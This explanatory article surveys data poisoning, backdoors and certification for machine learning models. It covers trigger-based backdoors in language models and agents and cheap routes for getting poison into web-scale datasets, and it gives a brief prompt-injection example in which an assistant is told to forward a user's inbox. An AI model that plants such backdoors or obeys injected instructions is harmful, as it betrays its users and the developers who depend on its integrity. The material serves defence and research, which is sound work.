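# Verifying machine learning systems when an adversary controls some of their data

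## What it means to verify a model when an adversary controls data

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples. To build a spam filter, for instance, a developer collects messages that people have already sorted and lets an algorithm find rules that fit them, rather than writing the rules by hand. Verifying the model means establishing, by some stated method, that it does what its users expect. This is difficult even when nobody has tampered with the data. If an adversary wrote part of the training data, or writes part of what the model reads later, the checker must also account for failures that the adversary designed and put where nobody is likely to look.

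The field that studies such attacks is called adversarial machine learning, and its vocabulary varies from paper to paper. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out common terms, and most of the definitions below stay close to its own.

### Training, use, and who can write to each

In supervised learning, the simplest setting, each training example pairs an input (such as the text of an email) with a label ("spam" or "not spam"). The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights, which usually start out random. The training algorithm runs some examples through the function, measures how far the answers are from the labels, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. The developer then fixes the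 weights and deploys the model, which receives new inputs without labels and returns predictions. A large language model learns in much the same way, except that nobody has to supply labels in the first and longest phase. In that phase the model learns to predict the next piece of the text itself, so any web page can serve as training material.

Outsiders can supply data during both training and use. Developers gather text and images from public websites, hire firms to label data, and retrain mail filters on newly arrived mail. Outsiders have even more access once a model is in use, since many models are built to take input from strangers.

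The problem first took practical form in spam filters. In 2004, John Graham-Cumming showed at a conference at MIT that a program could learn which words to add to a spam message so that a filter would let it through. Vassilev and colleagues date the first known attack on training data to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms. By 2008, they write, researchers had also attacked the training of spam filters, using spam full of words from legitimate mail so that a filter that learned from it began to block legitimate mail too.

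Data poisoning means adding or changing training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The poisoning budget is the number of examples the attacker may add, remove or change. It can be small. In a 2025 experiment on language models with up to 13 billion weights, 250 documents were enough. An adversarial example is an input altered at the time of use to make a trained model err, such as a stop sign marked so that a car's vision system reads it as a speed limit sign. Prompt injection is a similar attack on language models, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model reads as data. For example, an assistant summarising a user's inbox may read a stranger's message containing an order to forward the whole inbox elsewhere. The attack works because the application joins the developer's instructions and the stranger's text into one prompt.

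A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input meets a condition chosen by the attacker. An input, or part of one, that meets the condition is a trigger, and the function that decides which inputs do so is the trigger rule. The rule may be as crude as one odd word. It may also be a sentence structure or a writing style, and then, as Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out, blocking triggers one at a time is hopeless, because the attacker can always write another. (Kaneko calls the rule the "verifier", an unlucky name in a field where the verifier is usually the person doing the checking.)

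### What the attacker wants

Surveys of poisoning, including *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) and *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), sort attacks by goal, and victims are much more likely to notice attacks with some goals than with others.

An attacker who wants general damage tries to make the model wrong so often that nobody can use it, as in the 2008 attack on spam filters. Such attacks are a serious nuisance, but a developer who monitors accuracy will usually notice the drop.

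An attacker who wants one targeted error tries to leave the model's other behavior unchanged, so overall accuracy hardly changes. The attacker might want a malware scanner to pass a particular file, or a face recognition system to mistake a particular person for someone else. The attacker chooses the target input before training and does not need to alter it afterwards. Some attacks target a whole subgroup instead, such as all records that share a few features.

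A backdoor is a hidden conditional behaviour that the attacker can use even on inputs nobody had thought of at training time, but the attacker has to act twice, once to plant the behaviour and once to present the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control over both training and test data.

### Five channels

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker can change, what the attacker knows and what the attacker wants. Its first part comes down to a choice of channels, the routes by which the attacker's influence enters:

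- Labels. A contractor who sorts emails for the developer marks fifty fraudulent ones as genuine.
- Training inputs. Anyone can submit files to the shared platforms from which antivirus firms draw their training data. The attacker writes the files, and the platform's own software labels them. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) uses the term "clean-label" for poison of this sort, where the content appears to fit its label, so a reviewer who looks for wrong labels will find none.
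- Training randomness. A firm that trains models for clients starts from "random" numbers that it has in fact picked with care. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that for some kinds of model, under standard cryptographic assumptions, this alone can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find.
- Weights. Someone downloads a popular open model, edits the numbers, and uploads the result for others to use.
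- Input at the time of use. A man puts on a pair of patterned glasses before he walks up to a face recognition camera.

Kaneko divides the routes for backdoors in nearly the same way, but adds the case of a model that calls an outside service to decide whether an input is a trigger. Controlling the model's network connections handles that case better than inspecting the model.

The list matters because a guarantee usually covers only some of the channels. For instance, a proof that 100 poisoned examples cannot change a prediction does not protect against an attacker who edits the weights after training.

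### What the checker can see

The verifier, like the attacker, has limits. With black-box access, the verifier can only send queries and read the answers, while white-box access also lets them read the weights. Security papers use the same two terms for what the attacker knows, but here they describe the verifier's access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers the training data, documentation, code and the developer's internal findings.

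For poisoning, it helps to split that last category into two levels, the training data and the training record. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that white-box access typically includes the weights, the training procedure and the source code but not the data. A checker with that access can search the weights for odd structure but cannot search the examples for poison. A checker with only the data may find nothing wrong with the examples, but the weights may not have been trained on them. Linking the two requires a record of the specific steps that produced these weights from this data.

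According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), external researchers often can only query a model, while a company's own teams may have full access, and competition is making companies more restrictive. Query access lets auditors use the same test procedure on many different systems, and, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues, the answers faithfully reflect how a system behaves in practice. But they cover only the inputs the auditor thought to try, so they can miss a backdoor.

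### What the checker can claim

People use "verified" to mean several quite different things. The easiest way to tell them apart is to write down what a checker can justifiably claim when each kind of verification succeeds.

| Activity | What the checker can then assert |
|---|---|
| Testing | "On inputs drawn the way these were, the model fails less than x% of the time." |
| Certification | "No attack within this threat model changes this property of the output." |
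| Detection | "This model, data set or input shows signs of tampering." |
| Removal | "Whatever backdoor this model had, the trigger no longer works." |
| Provenance | "These data and these steps produced this model." |

None of these claims implies another. A provenance record can be accurate even though the model learned from poisoned data and still has a backdoor. Removal can succeed without anyone identifying the trigger. Detection itself covers several tasks, and Kaneko distinguishes between knowing that a backdoor exists, producing one working trigger, and reconstructing the whole trigger rule. A detector that finds nothing also supports a much weaker claim than one that finds something. A finding of "no sign of tampering" is only as reliable as the method's record against the attack in question, and the checker may not know which attack that is.

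In terms borrowed from logic, a verification method is sound if it never certifies a false claim and complete if it certifies every true one. Either property is trivial to get without the other, since a method that refuses every model is sound and one that approves every model is complete. Real certification methods generally keep soundness and give up some completeness, so they decline to certify many outputs that no attacker could change. Testing gives up soundness instead. Suppose a checker runs 10,000 tests and, if all pass, declares that the model never fails. This method is complete because it approves every model that never fails, but it is unsound because it also approves many models that do fail.

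### What ten thousand clean tests prove

A modest claim from testing can still be a good one. Let p be the unknown share of inputs on which the model fails, and draw n test inputs independently at random from the inputs the model will meet in use. The probability that all n tests pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get a 95% upper limit on p, find the value at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

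(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. With 10,000 clean tests, the limit is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. The rule is familiar in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it for samples of more than 30 to surgeons reporting complication rates of zero.

The derivation assumes that test inputs and real inputs come from the same source, and an attacker violates this assumption. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that pays an outside firm, Snoogle, to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The bank tests the model on held-out applications and finds it accurate. But Snoogle has built in a backdoor that responds to a slight change in the application, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount, and sells customers instructions for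 making that change.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the trigger pattern appears by chance in one honest application in a billion. The bank's 10,000 tests then have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting it. The bank correctly concludes that the failure rate on honest applications is below 0.03%. But if one applicant in a hundred buys Snoogle's service, 1% of all applications carry the trigger, more than thirty times the limit the bank calculated, and the model approves every one of them. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that the expected loss depends on how often the hidden condition holds in deployment, which can be far more often than in evaluation. Queries alone therefore cannot support a worst-case guarantee for a model that may contain such a condition.

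Running more random tests would not solve the bank's problem. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes a system that fails once in a billion times, which a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing. By the 3/n rule, the bank would need three billion clean tests to lower the limit on the failure rate to one in a billion, and the attacker can respond by making the trigger longer. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ possible strings of twenty letters, and each letter the attacker adds multiplies the number of random tests needed by 26.

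Deliberately searching for failures, as red teams do, is far better at finding them than testing at random. It still gives no upper limit on failures, because testers may miss a serious one, as *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) notes. For backdoors, it is an open question whether such a search can work even in principle. *Information Theory and Cryptography*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, says it might be impossible to detect a backdoor before the system meets the trigger.

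### Good on average, wrong on request

One might hope that learning theory offers something firmer than testing. Its standard guarantee, "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, runs as follows. Fix a distribution D from which inputs come, a tolerated error ε and a tolerated risk of bad luck δ. Given enough training examples from D, the learner will, with probability at least 1 − δ, produce a model that errs on at most a share ε of inputs drawn from D. In the version that Kaneko uses, for a class of models that contains a perfect one, the number of examples required is of the order of

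(d · log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε,

where d is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class of models can label in every possible way. It measures how flexible the class is and therefore how much data it needs.

Because ε is in the denominator, cutting the tolerated error tenfold takes more than ten times the data, and no finite amount brings ε to zero. The guarantee also doesn't specify where in the input space the errors lie. In ordinary use they are scattered and mostly harmless, but an attacker can concentrate them in one place. Triggered applications make up a billionth of the bank's distribution, so a model that is wrong on all of them can still meet a PAC guarantee with ε at one in a million.

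*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) distinguishes expected risk from worst-case risk. Developers minimise expected risk, the average loss over D, and estimate it on held-out data. Where a single catastrophic failure is unacceptable, the relevant measure is worst-case risk, the largest loss on any input. Even knowing the model's worst error in the neighbourhood of every test point would give only a lower bound on worst-case risk, because the attacker can choose inputs outside those neighbourhoods.

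Poisoning also breaks the PAC guarantee at an earlier step. The theorem assumes that the training examples come from D, which is false if an attacker wrote some of them. Poisoning can also corrupt the test data. Developers commonly set aside part of the collected data for testing, and if that part includes the attacker's mislabelled examples, the test counts the backdoored answer as correct. A checker who wants held-out data to count as evidence against poisoning has to collect and label it separately, from sources the attacker could not write to.

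## How little poisoned data is enough

Any guarantee against poisoning assumes a limit on how much data the adversary can poison. For years researchers expressed that limit as a percentage of the training data. Experiments since 2025 suggest that, for backdoors in language models, the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their share of the total, and that a few hundred can be enough to implant a simple behaviour.

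### The percentage assumption

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) studied the case where a customer pays an outside firm to train an image classifier and checks the result on held-out images. They first added handwritten digits with one bright pixel in the corner and a false label to a training set. The trained network's error rate on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, but it gave the attacker's chosen answer for more than 99.9% of digits with the bright pixel. They then built a traffic-sign detector that misclassified more than 90% of stop signs as speed limit signs when the stop signs had a small sticker on them. When they put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, the detector made the same mistake with 95% confidence.

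The digit attack still worked when poisoned images made up only 10% of the training set. A firm that runs the whole training process, as the attacker in *BadNets* does, can easily poison that much of the data, but a stranger who can only put pages on the web can't. Gu and colleagues noted that earlier research on poisoning typically let the attacker influence some fixed proportion of the data. Work on language models also assumed a fixed proportion, but a smaller one. In 2024, for instance, Zhang and colleagues let their attacker control 0.1% of the text.

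If an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data, large models are fairly safe, because the attacker's work grows with the model. Developers often train on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each weight in the model. At that ratio, 0.1% of the training text for a model with 600 million weights is 12 million tokens, or about 7,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. For a model with 13 billion weights, it is about 155,000 documents.

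### What 250 documents did

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch. They trained models of four sizes (600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights) on 20 tokens per weight, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each of these eight set-ups, they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random positions, and ran each combination with three random seeds.

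The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and normal text otherwise. To measure it they used perplexity, which expresses how hard a text is to predict. If a text has n tokens, and pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token given the ones before it, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ ln pᵢ).

Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. A perplexity of 50 means the text is as unpredictable as draws from 50 equally likely tokens.

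With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100, no attack succeeded. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoor worked about as well in the largest model even though the poisoned share was more than twenty times smaller. It also took hold at a similar stage of training in all the models, after they had been trained on a similar number of poisoned documents.

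One explanation Souly and colleagues offer is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the extra clean text. A strange phrase may also help the attacker because it hardly ever occurs in clean text, so more clean text doesn't teach the model anything different about it.

A second set of experiments used a subtler behaviour, a switch from English to German when the trigger appears. Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from halfway through, and varied the share of poison from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. The one exception was that the model needed more poisoned examples in total when they packed many into the same training step. They suspect that success depends on the number of successive weight updates that include some poison. If so, an outsider whose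 documents end up scattered through a huge training set has the arrangement that works best for the attack.

In tests, phrases that closely resembled the trigger almost never activated the backdoor. This makes such a backdoor hard to find by trial and error, because a nearly correct guess usually produces the same result as a completely wrong one.

The pattern also held for fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Outside contractors often write the examples for this stage. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They got a similar result with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through the company's public service.

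Further training on clean data weakened the language-switching backdoors. Souly and colleagues took three models whose backdoors worked almost every time and trained each for at least 1,700 more steps without poison. Success rates fell slowly and at different speeds. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. With only three cases, they declined to say what makes a backdoor last. A developer therefore can't infer from a certain amount of clean training that a backdoor is gone.

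The study has clear limits. Its backdoors were simple, its largest model was small by commercial standards, and its poisoned pretrained models did not go through the full post-training that a commercial assistant gets. The figure of 250 documents applies to one behaviour, and others may need more. News reports have sometimes applied it too broadly. *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, a Czech article on Russian propaganda from Centrum.cz, says that 250 documents are enough to get a piece of information into a model. Souly and colleagues tested hidden responses to a trigger and did not try to change a model's answers to factual questions about the world.

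The share of poison does seem to matter when the attacker wants general damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained matched pairs of models with and without poison and compared their perplexity on clean text. They found that the relative increase, Δ, roughly follows

Δ ≈ C · εᵃ,

where ε is the poisoned share of the training data and C and a are constants that depend on the model and on how long it has trained. Simple theory predicts a = 2. A small amount of poison moves the weights a distance proportional to ε, but a well-trained model sits at the bottom of a valley in the loss, where the ground is nearly flat, so the loss rises only with the square of that distance. The measured exponents were not whole numbers. Halder and colleagues show that this can happen when rare examples carry much of what the model learns. For any positive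 exponent, though, dilution helps the defender. With a = 1, a share ten times smaller does a tenth of the damage, and with a = 2 it does a hundredth. A developer who collects more clean text is better protected against vandalism, but probably not against a backdoor.

### A harder behaviour that outlasts clean training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues investigated two questions that Souly and colleagues had left open. They wanted to know whether poisoned pretraining text could make an agent (a model whose output a computer executes as commands) run a program of the attacker's choice, and whether such a backdoor would survive post-training. Earlier work on "sleeper agents" had found that backdoors can outlast safety training, but the researchers had inserted those backdoors by fine-tuning.

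Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then gave each model three stages of clean post-training: worked examples, human preferences between pairs of answers, and rewarded practice on command-line tasks. They tested two triggers: an ordinary-looking kind of file path that a user's own request might contain, and a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. They ran the agent 32 times on each test prompt and counted the attack as successful if the agent issued the attacker's command at least once.

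| Model size (weights) | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The scoring rule makes these numbers look high. If the 32 tries are independent, a score of 92.7% could come from an average success rate of only about 8% per try. Hu and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. This argument is reasonable for an attack that takes over a machine.

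Ordinary tests would not have revealed the backdoor. The poisoned models never issued the command on a standard set of harmless command-line requests, and they did so in at most 0.06% of samples on the rare-string prompts with the trigger removed. Their scores on general benchmarks after pretraining were within a point of those of unpoisoned models. The attack's success rate was low straight after pretraining, because the models had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. In the 4-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger, it reached 92.0% after the first stage of clean post-training and then barely changed. A developer who tested the pretrained model, found little, and then used only clean data would still have shipped the backdoor.

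The experiment gives much weaker support to the idea that a few hundred documents would be enough for this kind of behaviour. At 0.1%, the poison amounts to roughly half a million documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents (0.0005% of the text, or about 500,000 tokens) with the 4-billion model and the rare-string trigger, and the agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. That comes from a single run, and another with twenty times as much poison reached only 0.8%, so the figures at this level are mostly noise. In the earlier study, slightly less poison, 420,000 tokens, reliably produced gibberish. Hu and colleagues did not try the more effective file-path trigger with so little poison. They also did not vary the amount of clean text, so the table shows that larger models learned more from the same poison, but not whether the required number of documents stays constant as the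 training set grows.

Some poison fades more in larger models. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted a preference for one company over a rival, with no trigger, in models of 65 million to 1.3 billion weights. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the larger ones kept less than 15%. The two studies differ in too many ways to say why their results differ. One possibility is that fine-tuning on ordinary conversation changes how a model answers ordinary questions about companies, but not how it responds to a trigger that does not appear in the conversations.

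### How an outsider gets into the training set

In all these experiments, the researchers put the poisoned data in themselves. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) worked out how hard it would be for a real outsider to get poisoned data into a training set.

Carlini and colleagues first studied image datasets that are distributed as lists of web addresses with captions. The publisher fixes the list, but each user downloads the images later, from whoever owns the websites at that point. Some of the domain names have expired, and anyone can buy them. They estimated that $60 would have bought control of about 40,000 images, or 0.01%, of LAION-400M, a widely used dataset of about 400 million images. On the day another dataset, COYO-700M, was released, they found that less than $1,000 would buy control of 0.1% of it.

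For "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical", researchers bought some of the expired domains that image datasets still linked to, served no images, and logged the requests to see whether anyone still downloaded the datasets. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model on it. Although the attacker in this setup cannot change the captions, the model misclassified the chosen target image 60% of the time. There were therefore signs well before 2025 that a small absolute number of poisoned examples could be enough.

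Wikipedia could be poisoned in a different way. Anyone can edit it, and editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but many developers train on periodic snapshots of the whole site. An edit that is live when the snapshot reaches the article stays in that snapshot permanently, even if someone reverts it a minute later. The snapshots ran on a predictable schedule, so an attacker could time edits to be captured. Carlini and colleagues used past edits and the time editors took to revert them to estimate that well-timed changes could have got into 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2%. They made no edits themselves, and they concede that rate limits and bans would probably keep a real attacker below these figures.

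After Carlini and colleagues warned the publishers, six of the image datasets added cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that change if even one bit of a file changes. The most popular download tool can now check them. But three large datasets that came out in 2023, after the first version of the paper, had no hashes. A strict check also discards every image that has changed, even harmlessly. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. Most of the other images still online had presumably changed for innocent reasons such as resizing. And a matching hash proves only that an image hasn't changed since the publisher indexed it, so the check won't catch an image that was already poisoned by then.

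Carlini and colleagues proposed two defenses for Wikipedia snapshots. One is to take articles in random order over 24 hours, which they estimated would protect 89.5% of them from vandalism at random times. The other is to hold each snapshot back until editors have reviewed it. They had no comparable remedy for a general web crawl, which has no trusted original to compare with and no editor to undo bad changes.

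Most of the text for language models comes from such crawls, and Graf and colleagues looked at one way into them, the comment sections under web pages. To avoid harming real sites they simulated the attack, replacing comments in saved copies of pages and running the copies through a standard data-cleaning process. Their estimate multiplies three numbers:

- 3.4% of the pages they sampled had comments.
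- The planted text survived conversion to plain text 71.9% of the time.
- About 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters for language and quality.

About 0.13% of the pages an attacker tries to poison would reach the final dataset, so getting 250 poisoned pages into it would take about 190,000 attempts, which is feasible with automated posting. According to the same analysis, web advertisements would not work because their content never reaches the extracted text.

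The estimate probably overstates what an attacker can do, because it treats every page with comments as one the attacker can post to, though many sites require a login or have moderators. It also can't be combined directly with the 250-document result. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents in the earlier experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, and nobody has shown that 250 short comments would plant the same backdoor. Still, an attacker with a few thousand dollars and some patience can plausibly get hundreds of documents into a large web dataset. A guarantee that assumes fewer does not cover such an attacker, and later sections show how hard it is to certify a model against even 250.

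### What has happened outside the laboratory

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that anyone had already carried out the expired-domain attack. They searched two datasets for websites that had changed both owner and images. The only real match belonged to a domain speculator whose site returned advertisements. The researchers knew of no real-world poisoning of a web-scale dataset.

The most cited case is now the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. It published some 3.6 million articles in 2024, and researchers believe the articles are meant mainly for search engines and web crawlers, since few people read them. NewsGuard, an organisation that monitors misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories from the network. PSM's *Росія отруює чатботи пропагандою* reports that the chatbots repeated the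 false claims 33% of the time. La Nación's *Advierten por posibles infiltraciones de propagandas rusas en inteligencias artificiales* recounts that chatbots confirmed a story that Armenia's prime minister had tried to sell gold from the Amulsar mine to Turkish companies at a discount. NewsGuard published its first results in March 2025 and repeated the test in January 2026, when some chatbots had improved and others had not.

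The evidence mostly points to poisoned search results, although journalists often describe this as the poisoning of AI models. Many chatbots search the web when they receive a question, paste the pages they find into the prompt and write an answer from them, without any change to the weights. PCtipp's *KI fällt auf Moskaus Fake-News-Lawine rein* reports that seven of the ten chatbots in NewsGuard's first test named specific Pravda articles as their sources, as one would expect if they had just looked them up. Researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue suggest that searches on some questions return mostly propaganda because there is little other material online. How often this happens depends heavily on what people ask. When the German broadcaster NDR put 30 questions to chatbots, only two of the answers cited the network, according to Centrum.cz.

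In 2026 the British think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a Russian outlet under EU sanctions. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one in six answers supported or amplified the claims, and 52% explicitly rejected them. Demos itself writes about poisoning the material that chatbots retrieve, not their training data.

Poisoning search results takes far fewer documents. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) describes an attack called PoisonedRAG, which made the system give the attacker's answer more than 90% of the time with five planted documents for each targeted question. The effect is also easier to undo, because it ends when the search tool stops returning the pages. Poison in the model's weights remains after the website is gone, and the developer may have to retrain the model. An audit of the training data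 does not cover retrieved pages.

It is still unknown whether Pravda articles have also changed any model's weights. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit group that studies the network, thinks the articles probably flood training data, and with millions of them on the open web, crawlers have very likely collected some. Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies* summarises leaked plans, obtained by Bloomberg, in which a sanctioned Russian contractor proposed building reference websites to be scraped into AI training sets. But the plans are not evidence that the sites were built as intended, that their text got through a developer's filters, or that it changed a model's answers.

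A developer could largely determine whether the stories came from training data or web search by asking the same questions with search turned off, and by comparing models trained on data from before and after the network's articles appeared. If a model repeats a story without searching, and only the network has published that story, it must have come from the model's training data. Outsiders can run part of this test on models whose search can be disabled, but only the developer can check whether the articles are in the training set.

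## Proving a limit on what poisoned training data can change

If a developer can't keep a few hundred poisoned documents out of the training data, the next best option is to prove that they make no difference. Researchers can now produce such proofs, called certificates, but mostly for small models or for the last stage of training, and they become much harder to produce as the amount of poisoned data they must cover grows. Better methods will only partly help, because there are proven limits on what any training algorithm can achieve on poisoned data.

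### Limits on every learner

In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li used a model of an attacker that Leslie Valiant proposed in 1985. Each time the learner asks for a training example, it gets an honest one with probability 1 − η. With probability η, an adversary supplies any example it chooses. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the true rule, the distribution of inputs and the learner's internal state. Kearns and Li asked how large η can be before learning a model with error below ε becomes impossible.

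The threshold is η = ε/(1 + ε), where ε is the tolerated error. If ε is 5%, the threshold is 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* notes that this threshold holds for any number of training examples. It applies to every class of rules containing two rules that agree on one input and disagree on another, which covers practically any class a developer would use.

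An attacker can make two different truths produce the same training data. Suppose 5% of a company's mail comes from a new kind of sender, and the rest is easy to classify. Of every 1,000 honest examples, 50 come from the new senders. If their mail is spam, those 50 are labelled "spam", and the attacker adds 50 more labelled "genuine". If their mail is genuine, the 50 honest examples are labelled "genuine", and the attacker adds 50 labelled "spam". Either way, the developer receives 1,050 examples, 50 of them (4.8%) written by the attacker, and mail from the new senders carries each label 50 times. No algorithm can distinguish the two scenarios, so any fixed label for the new senders' mail will be wrong in one of them, misclassifying 5% of all mail. Collecting ten times as much data at the same rate of poisoning doesn't help, because each label then appears 500 times on the new senders' mail.

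This attacker does not need unlimited computing power or access to the learner's internal state. But the argument assumes that all the developer's data comes through the contaminated source. If an employee checks 20 messages from the new senders by hand, the two scenarios no longer look alike.

The theorem concerns average error, so it is not very informative about attacks that poison very little of the data. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. At that rate, the theorem rules out only an average error below about 0.00016%. But as with a PAC guarantee, the attacker can put all of those errors on inputs that contain a trigger.

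In Valiant's model, the attacker can replace only randomly selected examples. A contractor who can read the whole data set and choose which records to mislabel has more power. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of attacker in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* With unlimited computing time the difference hardly matters, because a brute-force search for the rule that fits the data best has an error of the order of η against either attacker. If an efficient algorithm has to work for every distribution of inputs, tolerating the weaker attacker implies tolerating the stronger one at the same rate, with a slight loss of accuracy. If it only has to work for one known distribution, the gap can be arbitrarily large under a standard cryptographic assumption. For some learning problems, efficient algorithms can then tolerate a thousand times more corruption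 in random places than in places the attacker picks. A guarantee against corruption in random places therefore may not hold against the contractor.

### An attacker with one input in mind

Many attackers only care about one input, such as their own loan application. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, let the attacker see both the training set and the test input before replacing a share η of the training examples. They then asked for what share of test inputs such an attacker can force a mistake. If the class of models contains a perfect rule, the best achievable answer is of the order of

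d · η,

where d is the VC dimension of the class.

To see where d comes from, suppose there are d rare kinds of input, each making up a share η of the data, and the label of one kind can't be inferred from the labels of the others. The attacker can overwrite roughly as many examples as one kind has. An attacker who wants general damage has to pick a kind in advance and can ruin the predictions for a share η of inputs. An attacker who knows the test input can overwrite the examples of whichever kind it belongs to, leaving the learner to guess. This attack works on any of the d kinds, which together make up a share dη of inputs.

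An attacker can do more damage when no rule fits the data perfectly, as is usual with real data. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) showed in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* that the unavoidable error beyond that of the best rule is then of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. Here d is the VC dimension of the class of rules and η is the fraction of training examples poisoned. With d = 10 and one poisoned example in 100,000, √(dη) is 1%, whereas dη, the order of the error when some rule fits perfectly, is 0.01%.

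The learner has to randomise to achieve this rate. Suppose all inputs look the same and their labels are close to an even split. A few changed examples can then flip the answer of a deterministic learner that goes with the majority, so an attacker who knows the correct answer can make the learner wrong nearly every time instead of half the time. If the learner picks its answer at random, with odds that shift gradually as the counts change, a few changed examples help the attacker very little. Chornomaz and colleagues also prove that the random bits don't have to be secret, as long as the distribution of the data was fixed independently of them. Their result doesn't cover an attacker who chooses the random bits.

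These bounds give no useful guarantee for large neural networks. A network's VC dimension generally grows at least in proportion to its number of weights. With 13 billion weights and 0.00016% of the training data poisoned, dη is around 20,000, and a bound on an error rate is useless once it exceeds 1. But the bounds describe the worst possible distribution of data. A particular prediction from a particular data set may be much safer, and certificates are used to try to prove that it is.

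### Splitting the data and taking a vote

A certificate against poisoning gives a number k for one prediction and guarantees that the prediction would have been the same whichever k training examples the attacker had changed. There are far too many possible versions of the data to find k by retraining the model on each one. According to *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, removing up to two examples from a set of 13 gives 92 versions, and removing up to ten from a set of 1,000 gives about 10²³.

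In 2020 Levine and Feizi proposed a way to avoid retraining, which they called Deep Partition Aggregation. It limits how far the influence of any one example can spread:

1. Split the training data into S disjoint parts, or shards, using a rule that looks only at the example itself. If the rule depended on an example's position in the list, inserting one document could push thousands of others into different shards.
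2. Train a separate model on each shard, with fixed random seeds.
3. At the time of use, give the input to all S models, count each model's answer as one vote, and output the answer with the most votes. Break ties by a fixed rule.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026) explain why this works in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. In the worst case, one changed example gives the attacker full control of the model trained on the shard containing it, so k changes control at most k votes. Each vote that moves from the leading answer to the runner-up narrows the gap by two, so k changes narrow it by at most 2k. If the gap is at least 2k + 1, the leader stays ahead. The proof does not depend on the type of model or the form of the poison.

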